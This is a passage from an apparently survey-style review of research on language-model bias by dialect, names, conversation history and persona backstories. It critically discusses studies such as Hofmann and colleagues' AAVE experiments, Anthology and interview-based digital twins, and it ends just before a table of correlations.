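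In this test, the model judges someone other than its user from a quotation, as it might when screening job applicants. It could show prejudice in these judgments and still give good advice to a user who writes in the same dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, so the two sets differed in subject as well as language. The results were similar, so they reported the two versions together.

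### Adjectives, jobs and trials

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies, begun in 1933, of the traits that Americans attribute to racial and ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They also asked the models about African Americans by name. These are the five adjectives that three of the models associated most strongly with each cue:

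| Model | African Americans, named | A speaker of AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

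Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes in the middle column overt and those in the last column covert, because the prompts for the last column don't mention race. They report that the covert stereotypes were more negative than any that the Princeton studies had recorded from people, and most similar to those recorded in 1933. The comparison is uneven because the people in the Princeton studies were responding to the name of a group, and nobody knows how negative their adjectives would have been if they had heard the dialect instead.

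For employment, the team had the models match occupations to the people who wrote the texts. The average association with AAVE was −0.046, so a typical job title was 4% to 5% less probable after a text in the dialect. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with AAVE, while cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in music and entertainment were among the most associated. A stronger association with the dialect predicted lower prestige, though it explained only 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs.

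The criminal cases were hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models chose conviction over acquittal in 68.7% of cases with AAVE and 62.1% with standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAVE and 22.8% with standard English. These percentages can't predict real verdicts, because courts don't decide cases on a tweet alone, but they show that the associations are strong enough to change a decision when there is little else to base it on.

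Larger models were better at predicting text in AAVE and showed less prejudice when the prompt named African Americans, but they showed more prejudice against speakers of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also studied the effect of human feedback, a form of training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, by comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of AAVE, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes widened because the overt ones became more favourable. The researchers also write that models with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison found no significant increase and covered only one pair of models.

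### Newer models and German dialects

Those models are now several generations old. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small commercial model from OpenAI. They asked the models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, instead of measuring the probabilities of adjectives.

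When the models rated one tweet at a time, they scored the standard versions more favourably on nearly every trait, but the differences were mostly small to moderate. For Llama, 75% of the traits had an effect size below 0.5 standard deviations. The effect for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, and the effect for determination was negligible. When the models rated both versions of a tweet together, the differences grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. A study that presents one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks job applicants against each other.

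Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, also had models compare two writers. They sampled 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, and paired each with a version in standard German. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, had to assign each of ten adjectives to Writer A or Writer B. In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of the two writers and then recommended, for example, which of them should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype.

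GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating dialect writers with being uneducated and 0.91 for decisions based on education, which means that about 95% of those decisions followed the stereotype. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family, including in all 22 significant comparisons for decisions based on dialect text. This agrees with what Hofmann and colleagues found about size in older models and a different language.

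The scores near 1 may reflect only a slight leaning, because the models had to choose between two writers and any consistent preference produces the maximum score. One of the six traits was "rural", and German dialects have more speakers outside the cities, so guessing that a Bavarian writer lives in the countryside reflects a real correlation. Assigning that writer to farm work because of the dialect is harder to defend.

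Both newer studies found that naming the dialect often increased the bias. In Bui and colleagues' decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons between naming a dialect and using it differed significantly, and naming the dialect produced more bias in 88% of those. Kondapally and colleagues found that labels increased bias in two of their three models when the tweets appeared side by side, but reduced it in Llama and DeepSeek when the models saw one tweet at a time. Both teams present this finding as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but their labels name a way of writing ("Writes in Alemannic German dialect"), whereas Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. A model could have learned from human feedback to avoid insulting Black people without learning anything about how to describe dialect speakers.

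The effects of dialect on how models treat quoted third parties do not always extend to users. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites a study by Kantharuban and others that found no significant differences between the universities and places to live that were recommended in response to AAVE and to standard English.

### What else changes with the dialect

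An experiment on dialect should change only the dialect, which is difficult. In the pair about bad dreams, the AAVE version uses "be" to mark something that happens regularly, which is a rule of the dialect's grammar. It also uses "cus" for "because" and "feelin" for "feeling", which people of every background write informally. The translation removes all of these at once, so Hofmann and colleagues tested features of AAVE separately, such as the habitual "be" and "ain't". They found that each evoked the stereotypes to some degree, though the strength varied a lot.

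In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect, but their prompts differed in more than dialect. The standard prompt asks the model to write a short one-sentence response. The AAVE version opens with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and then asks for "a quick lil' one-sentence response". Besides the dialect, it adds a greeting, an appeal for help and a much more casual tone. Haq and Saldías report that models refused less often in this condition than when users stated that they were Black, but the friendliness of the request could be part of the reason.

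Another possibility is that models treat dialect as text full of mistakes. To test this, Bui and colleagues randomly misspelled, deleted or replaced about half of the words in the standard German texts. The models were less biased against the garbled texts than against dialect on every trait except friendliness, so errors alone don't explain the result. Using Wikipedia articles also helps separate dialect from informality, because an encyclopedia article in Bavarian is no more conversational than one in standard German. However, the texts are unusual, since people mostly speak these dialects and rarely write them.

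#### Machine-made dialect

Researchers who need thousands of matched prompts often have a language model write them. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini produce the dialect. The generated texts contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, expressed in a tone so positive that it could be melodramatic. A test that uses such text measures how a model responds to a caricature, and the model might respond better or worse to a real speaker. Haq and Saldías used a language model to help draft their prompts, then checked them against descriptions of the dialects. They acknowledge that their results concern dialect signals and not the way native speakers write.

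The choice of rewriting model can also affect the comparison. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two GPT models each rewrote consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles representing combinations of age, education, income and urban or rural residence. Each model then decided the complaints it had rewritten itself. If one model's decisions differ more between styles, that model may be the more biased judge, or it may have exaggerated the styles more when rewriting. Having both models judge the same texts would separate these explanations.

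#### Why standard English is not a neutral control

Most of these experiments treat standard English as a control that gives the model no information about the user. Haq and Saldías also use it to represent White users. The same prompt can't serve both purposes, because it can't signal that the user is White and also be a neutral baseline.

Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race because the two overlap only in part. Standard English also suggests education and formality, so a difference in how a model responds to it and to African American English could reflect a preference for text that sounds educated as much as a bias against text that sounds Black. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain their findings, and concluded that neither explained them adequately.

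Dialect studies usually compare AAVE with Standard American English, but these differ in both prestige and the race of their typical speakers, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) adds Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin in a study of judgments related to housing. Nigerian Standard English is a prestigious variety whose speakers are mostly Black. If only prestige affected a model's judgments, the model should treat Nigerian Standard English like Standard American English, and if only race did, it should treat it like Nigerian Pidgin. Abdullah and Orji report bias along both dimensions.

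The choice of baseline also matters for attempts to fix the problem. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. They chose those scores because the scores were less negative, and they stress that they don't regard standard English as the norm. The training narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others.

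### Real conversations before an unrelated question

Kearney and colleagues avoided artificial dialect by using 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people talked to 21 language models and reported their gender, ethnicity, age, religion and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before each question on a list, as though the same user had gone on to ask it, and gave the result to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

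The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. As with Tonneau and colleagues' questions, the right answer never depended on who was asking, and a doctor confirmed this for the medical ones. The wording was the same for every user, so any consistent difference in the answers given to women and men, for example, had to come from the earlier conversation.

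Kearney and colleagues measure sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the percentage of questions on which a group's answers differed significantly from a reference group's. In Llama 3, Black and White users got significantly different answers to a little under half of the medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Bias is whether the differences across all the questions in an area point the same way. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones, and were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor. Not every difference disadvantaged the minority group. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and both models more often advised most non-White groups to seek medical attention.

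The sensitivity figures are less alarming than they sound. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. For yes-or-no questions, they measured the probability of "yes", which can rise from 0.60 to 0.62 without changing the answer a user would see. For salaries, they recorded the actual recommendation, and the largest ethnic or gender difference was just over $400.

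Most of PRISM's Black participants are from Africa, and most of its African participants are Black, so differences by race can't be separated from differences by region. Comparing these results with those for African American names or dialect also means comparing different populations.

### Topic, emotion and group membership

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated this experiment to find out how big the differences are and what causes them. They used three other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B), 50 questions from each area, and the answers the models actually gave. They also added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset to PRISM. Most of the added conversations began with one of 560 set prompts.

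Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, at most about two answers out of 50 differed. But two individual conversations could lead to recommended salaries $20,000 apart. Having an earlier conversation rather than none also made a much larger difference than the group did.

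Even the direction of a gap can vary between studies. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got lower salary recommendations, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger users got slightly lower ones. The studies used different models, question selection and statistical controls, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Neither finding supports a general statement about how language models treat older people.

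Neplenbroek and colleagues then tested whether models can infer users' characteristics from their conversations. They asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven characteristics of PRISM users. It beat a baseline of always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Classifiers trained on the internal states of Llama and Gemma usually beat this baseline in some layers, but not by much. These results make it unlikely that a model first works out the user's ethnicity and then adjusts its advice, though it could still respond to group membership in some way that neither method detects.

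Earlier work had suggested that models were good at inferring a user's demographic group from conversation. For *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek and others filled conversation templates with foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people stereotypically associate with a group. Models pick up such cues much more easily than the ones in ordinary conversation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter version of this design, in which GPT-4o writes matched five-turn dialogues that keep the topic fixed and add one identity cue to each user turn. This removes the influence of topic, but real users seldom give so many clues in five messages.

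To find out what does predict the answers, Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a regression on the user's demographics and features of each conversation, including its topic, emotions, sentiment, politeness, readability and length. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Emotion was a much weaker one, while politeness, certain categories of words and demographics also had some influence. Conversations about luxury travel raised Llama's salary recommendations, while those about tight budgets or job searches lowered them. Users who had discussed their pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, and those who had asked for creative writing were less likely. Talking about abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable.

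A direct comparison shows the relative sizes. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users:

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The salaries for two users from the same group who discuss the same topic differ by $1,483. Changing the group adds at most $25 to that difference, and changing the topic adds between $173 and $194. Group and topic label therefore leave most of the variation in this dataset unexplained. Finer differences in topic may account for part of it, since PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad topics. In the second dataset, which has 560 opening prompts, the full set of features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salaries.

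People in different groups also tend to talk about different things. Younger users discuss job searches more often, which helps explain their lower salaries, and users in Europe and the Americas discuss pets more often, which helps explain why models more often advise them to see a doctor. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore describe topics as proxies for groups "to some extent". The qualification is justified, because adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographics by only about 15%. The rest could come from finer differences in topic, from style, or from information about the group that the other tests missed.

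### Language or group membership

One could object that the model is reacting to what users write rather than to their demographic group. A White teenager who writes in AAVE would get the same response as a Black one, and a Black lawyer who writes in standard English would avoid the penalty. Likewise, a model that lowers a salary after a chat about cheap flights would be reacting to the topic, not the user's age.

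People have long faced discrimination for the way they speak. Hofmann and colleagues cite experiments in which callers who sounded Black or Chicano had less success getting appointments to view housing in mostly White areas. They also cite an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used AAVE. Bui and colleagues cite evidence that German dialect speakers earn less. A landlord who hangs up on a caller because of how he talks harms him, whatever the landlord believes about his race, and a model that treats people worse for their dialect harms them too.

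This reply works less well for topics. AAVE has long been a marker of race, and its speakers can't easily be expected to drop it, but neither is true of talking about cheap flights. If mentioning cheap flights changes a model's salary advice, the advice is arbitrary and therefore faulty for everyone. It disadvantages one group relative to another only to the extent that one group discusses the topic more. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user. This helped only with the political questions, as one would expect if the models were mostly reacting to something other than the user's characteristics.

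The objection does limit what researchers can conclude about groups. Suppose that writing in a dialect lowers a user's chance of getting good advice by five percentage points. If 30% of one group's messages are in that dialect and 2% of everyone else's, the average gap is 5 × 0.28, or 1.4 points. If members of the group usually switch to standard English when they write to a chatbot, the gap could be close to zero, although those who don't switch still lose the full five points. An experiment with paired texts can measure the five-point effect, but estimating the gap between groups also requires knowing how often each group writes to chatbots in the dialect.

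## Biographical backstories and interviews

A label, name or dialect gives a model one or two facts about a person, and many different people fit them. A backstory is a life narrative of one or more paragraphs, placed before the question, that narrows the persona to one individual. It may state the person's age or income, but it also includes details that demographic forms omit, such as going to school hungry or liking to sit at the back of a cinema. Researchers hope that the model will then answer as that person would, and that the answers from a large collection of backstories will match those of the group.

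Researchers can get backstories by having a model invent them or by interviewing real people. Inventing them is much cheaper, but an invented person has no real answers to compare with the model's.

### How Anthology works

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthology, the best-known method for using invented life stories. It starts with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to be a helpful, polite chatbot. The team gave OpenAI's davinci-002 the prompt "Tell me about yourself", with a few follow-up questions about age, childhood and interests, and it produced about 10,000 stories. When they tried this with chatbots, the answers were short and evasive. One of the base model's narrators is a 23-year-old from the Dominican Republic who grew up in Queens and plays the guitar. Another, in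 their 60s, remembers a mother who spent the last of the money on roses when the family needed bread and milk.

Most stories don't give all the demographic facts that a survey records, so the next step was to estimate them. GPT-4o searched each story for explicit statements of age, income and education. For race, gender, political party and anything GPT-4o didn't find, Llama 3 read the story and answered a multiple-choice question about the narrator 40 times. If it chose "Black non-Hispanic" 30 times, the estimated probability that the narrator was Black non-Hispanic was 0.75.

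The researchers then matched the stories to the real people who had taken the survey. The weight of a match between person i and story j is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator has each of the person's traits:

w(i, j) = P_j(trait 1 of i) × P_j(trait 2 of i) × … × P_j(trait k of i)

Suppose the real person is a Black woman aged 30–49, and a story's probabilities for these traits are 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The story's weight is their product, 0.675. A second story with probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 1 has a weight of 0.095, so the first is the better match. Greedy matching gives each person the story with the highest weight, even if other people already have it. Maximum weight matching uses each story at most once and maximizes the total weight.

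In the final step of Anthology, the model receives the story followed by explicit labels for the matched person's demographics. It then answers six to eight survey questions in a row, with its earlier answers still in the context.

### Stories against short descriptions

Moon and colleagues used three Pew polls, on food and medicine, politics, and technology, to compare Anthology with two of Santurkar and colleagues' short prompts, the biography and the demographic questions with answers. They also tested stories that a chatbot wrote to fit a given set of traits. The table gives the average opinion distance between the models and the public, where lower is better. The questions differ from those of Lutz and colleagues, so the two studies' distances aren't comparable.

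| Prompt | Llama-3-70B: food | Politics | Technology | Mixtral-8x22B: food | Politics | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Demographic questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Story, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Story written to order | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |

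The distance between two random halves of the human respondents was 0.057 to 0.091, so every method matched the respondents far less closely than a second human sample would.

With Llama, the matched stories beat the better of the two short prompts in all three polls, by 3% to 10%. With Mixtral, on politics and technology, the short biography came closer to the public than the matched stories. Moon and colleagues nevertheless write that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods. Their abstract reports improvements of up to 18% in matching people's answers and 27% in consistency, but these figures correspond to the differences they found between greedy and random matching, not between stories and short prompts.

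In the random matching test, the model received a person's correct demographics with a randomly chosen story. Llama's distance on the food poll was 0.270, worse than with either of the short prompts that had no story. Variety among the prompts therefore isn't enough to improve the results. A story that doesn't fit the person seems to move the model's answers away from the group's, even when the prompt also names the group.

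Stories also worked better for some groups than others. On the food poll, Llama's distance was 0.233 for White respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. It was 0.200 for people under 50 and 0.303 for those 65 and over. The short prompts had similar gaps. Moon and colleagues partly blame the small number of suitable stories for minority respondents, which leads to poorer matches.

### Longer stories

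Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether backstories prevent misportrayal when personas support one of the two main American parties. They made the stories longer by having base models answer open-ended interview questions from the American Voices Project, a collection of oral histories. The interview format in Lutz and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, supplied only the persona's race and gender. A second model checked each answer in the backstories and rejected it if it contradicted an earlier one or contained stray text. This produced about 40,000 stories, averaging about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words).

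In one of the simulated surveys, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Each party's supporters rated it about 1.6 points higher on the survey's scale than its opponents did. When Mistral-Small received only demographic questions and answers, its personas showed a difference of 0.05 points for the Democratic Party and 0.12 for the Republican Party. Anthology's stories increased these differences to 1.00 and 1.01, and the longer stories to 1.02 and 1.07. For this model, adding a story had a much larger effect than lengthening it. With Mixtral, the longer stories increased the differences from 0.71 and 0.60 to 1.26 and 1.32. All of these differences are smaller than the human one.

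Kang and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o write expert reflections on a persona's story before predicting its answers. The average differences between partisans were closer to the human ones, at 1.26 and 1.49, but the answers within each party varied too little, even though each persona had a whole life story. This flattening raised the standardized effect to more than 3.6, compared with about 2.2 in people.

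Without the consistency check, the stories contained contradictions, computer code and, in one case, a credit for hurdy-gurdy sound effects. Filtering these out reduced the opinion distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans in a survey about how partisans think their opponents see them. Some of the rejected text had nothing to do with party membership, so part of a story's effect can come from details unrelated to the group.

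*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) turned these methods into a website where researchers can choose a population and run a survey without writing code. The site has 34,907 stories and keeps a probability distribution for each of a narrator's traits instead of assigning the narrator to one group. A story with a 0.6 probability of having a female narrator counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man.

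Yu and colleagues repeated Moon and colleagues' three polls with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The opinion distances were 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139, 23% to 37% lower than with the better short prompt in each poll. The improvement was larger than in the original study, but this isn't an independent replication because two researchers, Joseph Suh and David Chan, worked on all three projects. Yu and colleagues recommend the platform for testing surveys before giving them to people, not for replacing human respondents.

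They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the funnier of two captions for 49 cartoons from *The New Yorker*. It chose the caption the public preferred 59.8% of the time with backstories, compared with 52.0% with short demographic descriptions. The public vote doesn't measure any particular group's sense of humour, so the backstories must have helped for some reason other than giving the model information about a group.

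### Interviews with real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used real people's life stories so they could compare each simulated answer with the person's own. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and several other tests. When they repeated these two weeks later, they gave the same answer to a survey question 79.5% of the time, which sets a realistic standard for a simulation.

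The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent commercial model. The model predicted each participant's answers to the General Social Survey from one of five descriptions. When the description included answers from this survey, the researchers removed the question the model had to predict.

| Description given to the model | Answers predicted correctly | As a share of people's own consistency |
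|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Short self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The last column makes the results look better than they are. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Demographics and self-written paragraphs therefore add almost no accuracy over that guess. The interview closes half of the gap between the guess and people's own consistency.

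The short paragraphs did not help, even though participants wrote them about themselves. Simulations based on these paragraphs agreed with a prediction from demographics 15.6 percentage points more than with the person who had written the paragraph.

Interviews seem to help mainly because they contain relevant facts. Summarizing them as bullet points removed the participants' way of speaking, but accuracy fell only to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript reduced it to 67.1%. Park and colleagues had removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with interview questions, but the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. These results suggest that a narrative's natural voice contributes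 little, at least with a model like Claude, although Moon and colleagues consider it an important part of a backstory.

Better predictions for individuals also improved some results for the whole sample. Demographic personas overstated how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. With personas based on interviews and survey answers, it fell to 0.38. In five psychology experiments, demographic personas exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and these personas reduced this to 4.9.

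In economic games played for real money, no description predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. The combined description narrowed the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, but the gap between racial groups was 1.8 points larger with interviews alone than with demographics.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data. The interviews are not public, which limits what other teams can check.

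### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Simulations of particular people from detailed records are often called digital twins. The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported that its simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again, and start-ups selling similar products have attracted large investments. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether twins also work on questions unlike those used to build them. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies on subjects including luxury goods, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation.

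Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of possible answers and subtracting the result from one. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
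| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of additional answers did not significantly change accuracy, but they improved the correlation. A model can be accurate without being able to tell people apart. If nearly everyone answers 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 5 will rarely be far off. The additional answers made the model somewhat better at telling people apart, though a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. The twins' averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking only ten people.

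Park and colleagues' results look much better, partly because their interviews covered family, work, religion and politics, which are also the subjects of the General Social Survey. A life story is less useful for predicting how someone will respond to an unusual experiment on luxury goods. The interviews failed to predict behaviour in economic games, which fits this explanation. However, the studies used different measures, so the difference in subject matter may not explain the whole gap.

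Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report a similar pattern from four experiments for the survey company Verasight. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and more data didn't help. Published polls on Trump's approval are easy to find, so a model may do well on that question without simulating anyone. Verasight has a commercial interest in human surveys, just as Simile has one in simulations.

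### Stereotypes that enter twice

The narrators in Anthology are invented, so their race is whatever Llama 3 infers from the story. The model's associations therefore influence which stories represent each group. Suppose the model associates poverty and churchgoing with Black Americans. It will give stories about poor churchgoers a high probability of having a Black narrator, and the matching rule will then assign those stories to Black respondents. A story about an accountant who sails at weekends will probably represent a White respondent, even though plenty of Black Americans would fit it. The model uses the same associations again when it answers the survey as a poor, churchgoing Black narrator.

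Moon and colleagues used davinci-002 to write the stories and Llama 3 to assign most of the traits, but Llama 3 also answered the survey in half of the main tests. Even using a different model for each step wouldn't remove the associations that models share. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) examined how three models portray AI companions of different races. The models differed in which races they portrayed as more aggressive, but all of them portrayed Asian companions as more submissive.

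The matching rule adds its own error because it multiplies the probabilities as though the traits were independent. Suppose a story suggests either a Black man or a Hispanic woman, with equal probability. Separate questions about race and gender would give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the rule would assign 0.25 to a Black woman, although the story doesn't suggest one.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred traits in Anamnesis may contain errors and stereotypical associations, but they don't estimate how many. Researchers could check this by having the model guess race from autobiographies by people who had reported their own, then measuring how often it was wrong and for whom. Park and colleagues avoid the problem at this step because their participants reported their own demographics.

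Writing a backstory to fit chosen traits also removes the need to guess them, but the traits then shape the whole story. One of Moon and colleagues' examples begins "I am a 65-year-old male who identifies as White non-Hispanic". The narrator has a postgraduate degree and lives on less than $20,000 a year. He describes a contented retirement of hiking, photography and grandchildren, but never mentions how he manages on that income.

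This cheerfulness is common in personas written by AI. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-generated user profiles with ten by experts in human–computer interaction who had little experience writing them. Readers could tell the two kinds apart, and the AI profiles were significantly more positive and stereotypical. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025), a review of 81 articles, lists "algorithmic othering" among the ethical concerns about such profiles. Othering means treating a group as fundamentally different from everyone else. People helped evaluate the profiles in only 16% of the articles, so stereotypes could easily go unnoticed.

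Stories from base models are less uniformly pleasant. One of Moon and colleagues' narrators describes abuse and addiction in the family home. Such accounts make the stories more varied, but they don't show that hardships are distributed among groups as they are in real life.

### One person or a whole group

An Anthology story describes one person, but the method can assign it to more than one respondent. The weight of a match depends only on the respondent's demographics, so under greedy matching, two respondents with the same age, gender, race, education and income will receive the same story unless several stories tie for the highest weight. The story then represents everyone in that narrow group, much as a label would. Giving each respondent a separate story through one-to-one matching did not improve the results, since greedy matching gave lower opinion distances in all six of Moon and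 colleagues' comparisons.

Park and colleagues' interviews do specify individuals. To learn about a group, researchers have to combine the simulated answers, and good individual predictions can still produce a bad group estimate. Suppose the model correctly assigns each of 100 people a 60% chance of answering yes. If it gives each person's most likely answer, it will be right about 60 times, but the group estimate will be 100% yes instead of about 60%.

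Backstories also make it harder to isolate the effect of group membership. In a short prompt, a researcher can change "Black" to "White" and leave everything else the same. Making that change in a backstory tests the effect of the label on one particular life, which may be more typical of one group than the other. Replacing the whole story also changes the person's childhood, job and family. Researchers would need many stories for each group to attribute a difference in answers to the group rather than to the particular people in the stories.

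Details of individual lives may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find out how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that uses no interviews or individual records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given only a few examples, scored 82.9% and 80.9%. These results come from the same families of surveys that the system was trained on, and both Claude models were more accurate on new questions. The scores also don't measure how much the members of a group disagree with one another.

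## Whether different cues for the same group agree

Most of the experiments described so far used one or two kinds of cue. In 2026, two teams each gave models the same questions with many kinds of cue, to see whether the cues led to the same conclusion about a group. Weeber and colleagues report "very strong correlations" between cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report that cues for the same group only partly agree. These findings don't contradict each other, because the teams correlated different quantities. Both teams also found that changing the cue can change which group seems to get better answers.

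### The two experiments

Tonneau and colleagues started with 501 questions about health, salaries and the law from Kearney and colleagues' benchmark. They varied the symptoms, jobs and cities to make 14,440 questions, each answered with yes, no or a salary figure. They asked every question without a cue, in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), after names from three lists, after conversations from two datasets, and after explicit labels, for a total of 14.8 million prompts. The groups were Black and White Americans, and men and women. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-5.2, a much stronger commercial model from December 2025.

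Weeber and colleagues asked only 1,666 questions but covered more groups and models. Their ten personas each specified only a gender (three options), a race or ethnicity (four), or an age group (three). The six cues were a name or a label, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and a conversation before the question that came from either a real person or a language model. The study did not test dialect. Seven models answered questions from Kearney and colleagues' benchmark, judged whether medical claims were true, and decided whether Reddit users were at fault in quarrels they had described. The models also wrote texts on political issues, and another model rated each text's stance.

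### Similar answers with opposite gaps

Weeber and colleagues found correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 for every pair of cues. They correlated the answers themselves, though, and much of the variation in answers comes from the questions. For example, a model recommends a higher salary to a software engineer than to a museum educator whatever demographic cue the prompt contains.

The invented salaries below show how little such a correlation can tell us about groups:

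| Job | Black user, by name | White user, by name | Black user, by label | White user, by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant | $40,200 | $40,000 | $39,500 | $41,000 |
| Accountant | $100,200 | $100,000 | $99,500 | $101,000 |
| Surgeon | $160,200 | $160,000 | $159,500 | $161,000 |

Across the three jobs, the correlation between any two columns is exactly 1. Yet the model recommends $200 more to Black users when the cue is a name and $1,500 less when it is a label. An auditor would therefore report either a slight advantage or a disadvantage for Black users, depending on which cue they used.

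In the real data, the correlation for salaries was above 0.98 for every pair of cues. For medical claims, where typical answers vary less from question to question, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.90.

Tonneau and colleagues removed the differences between questions by correlating shifts from the uncued answers. If the model in the invented example recommended $40,000, $100,000 and $160,000 without a cue, each column's shift would be the same for every job, and there would be nothing left to correlate. These are the average correlations they found between cues for the same racial group:

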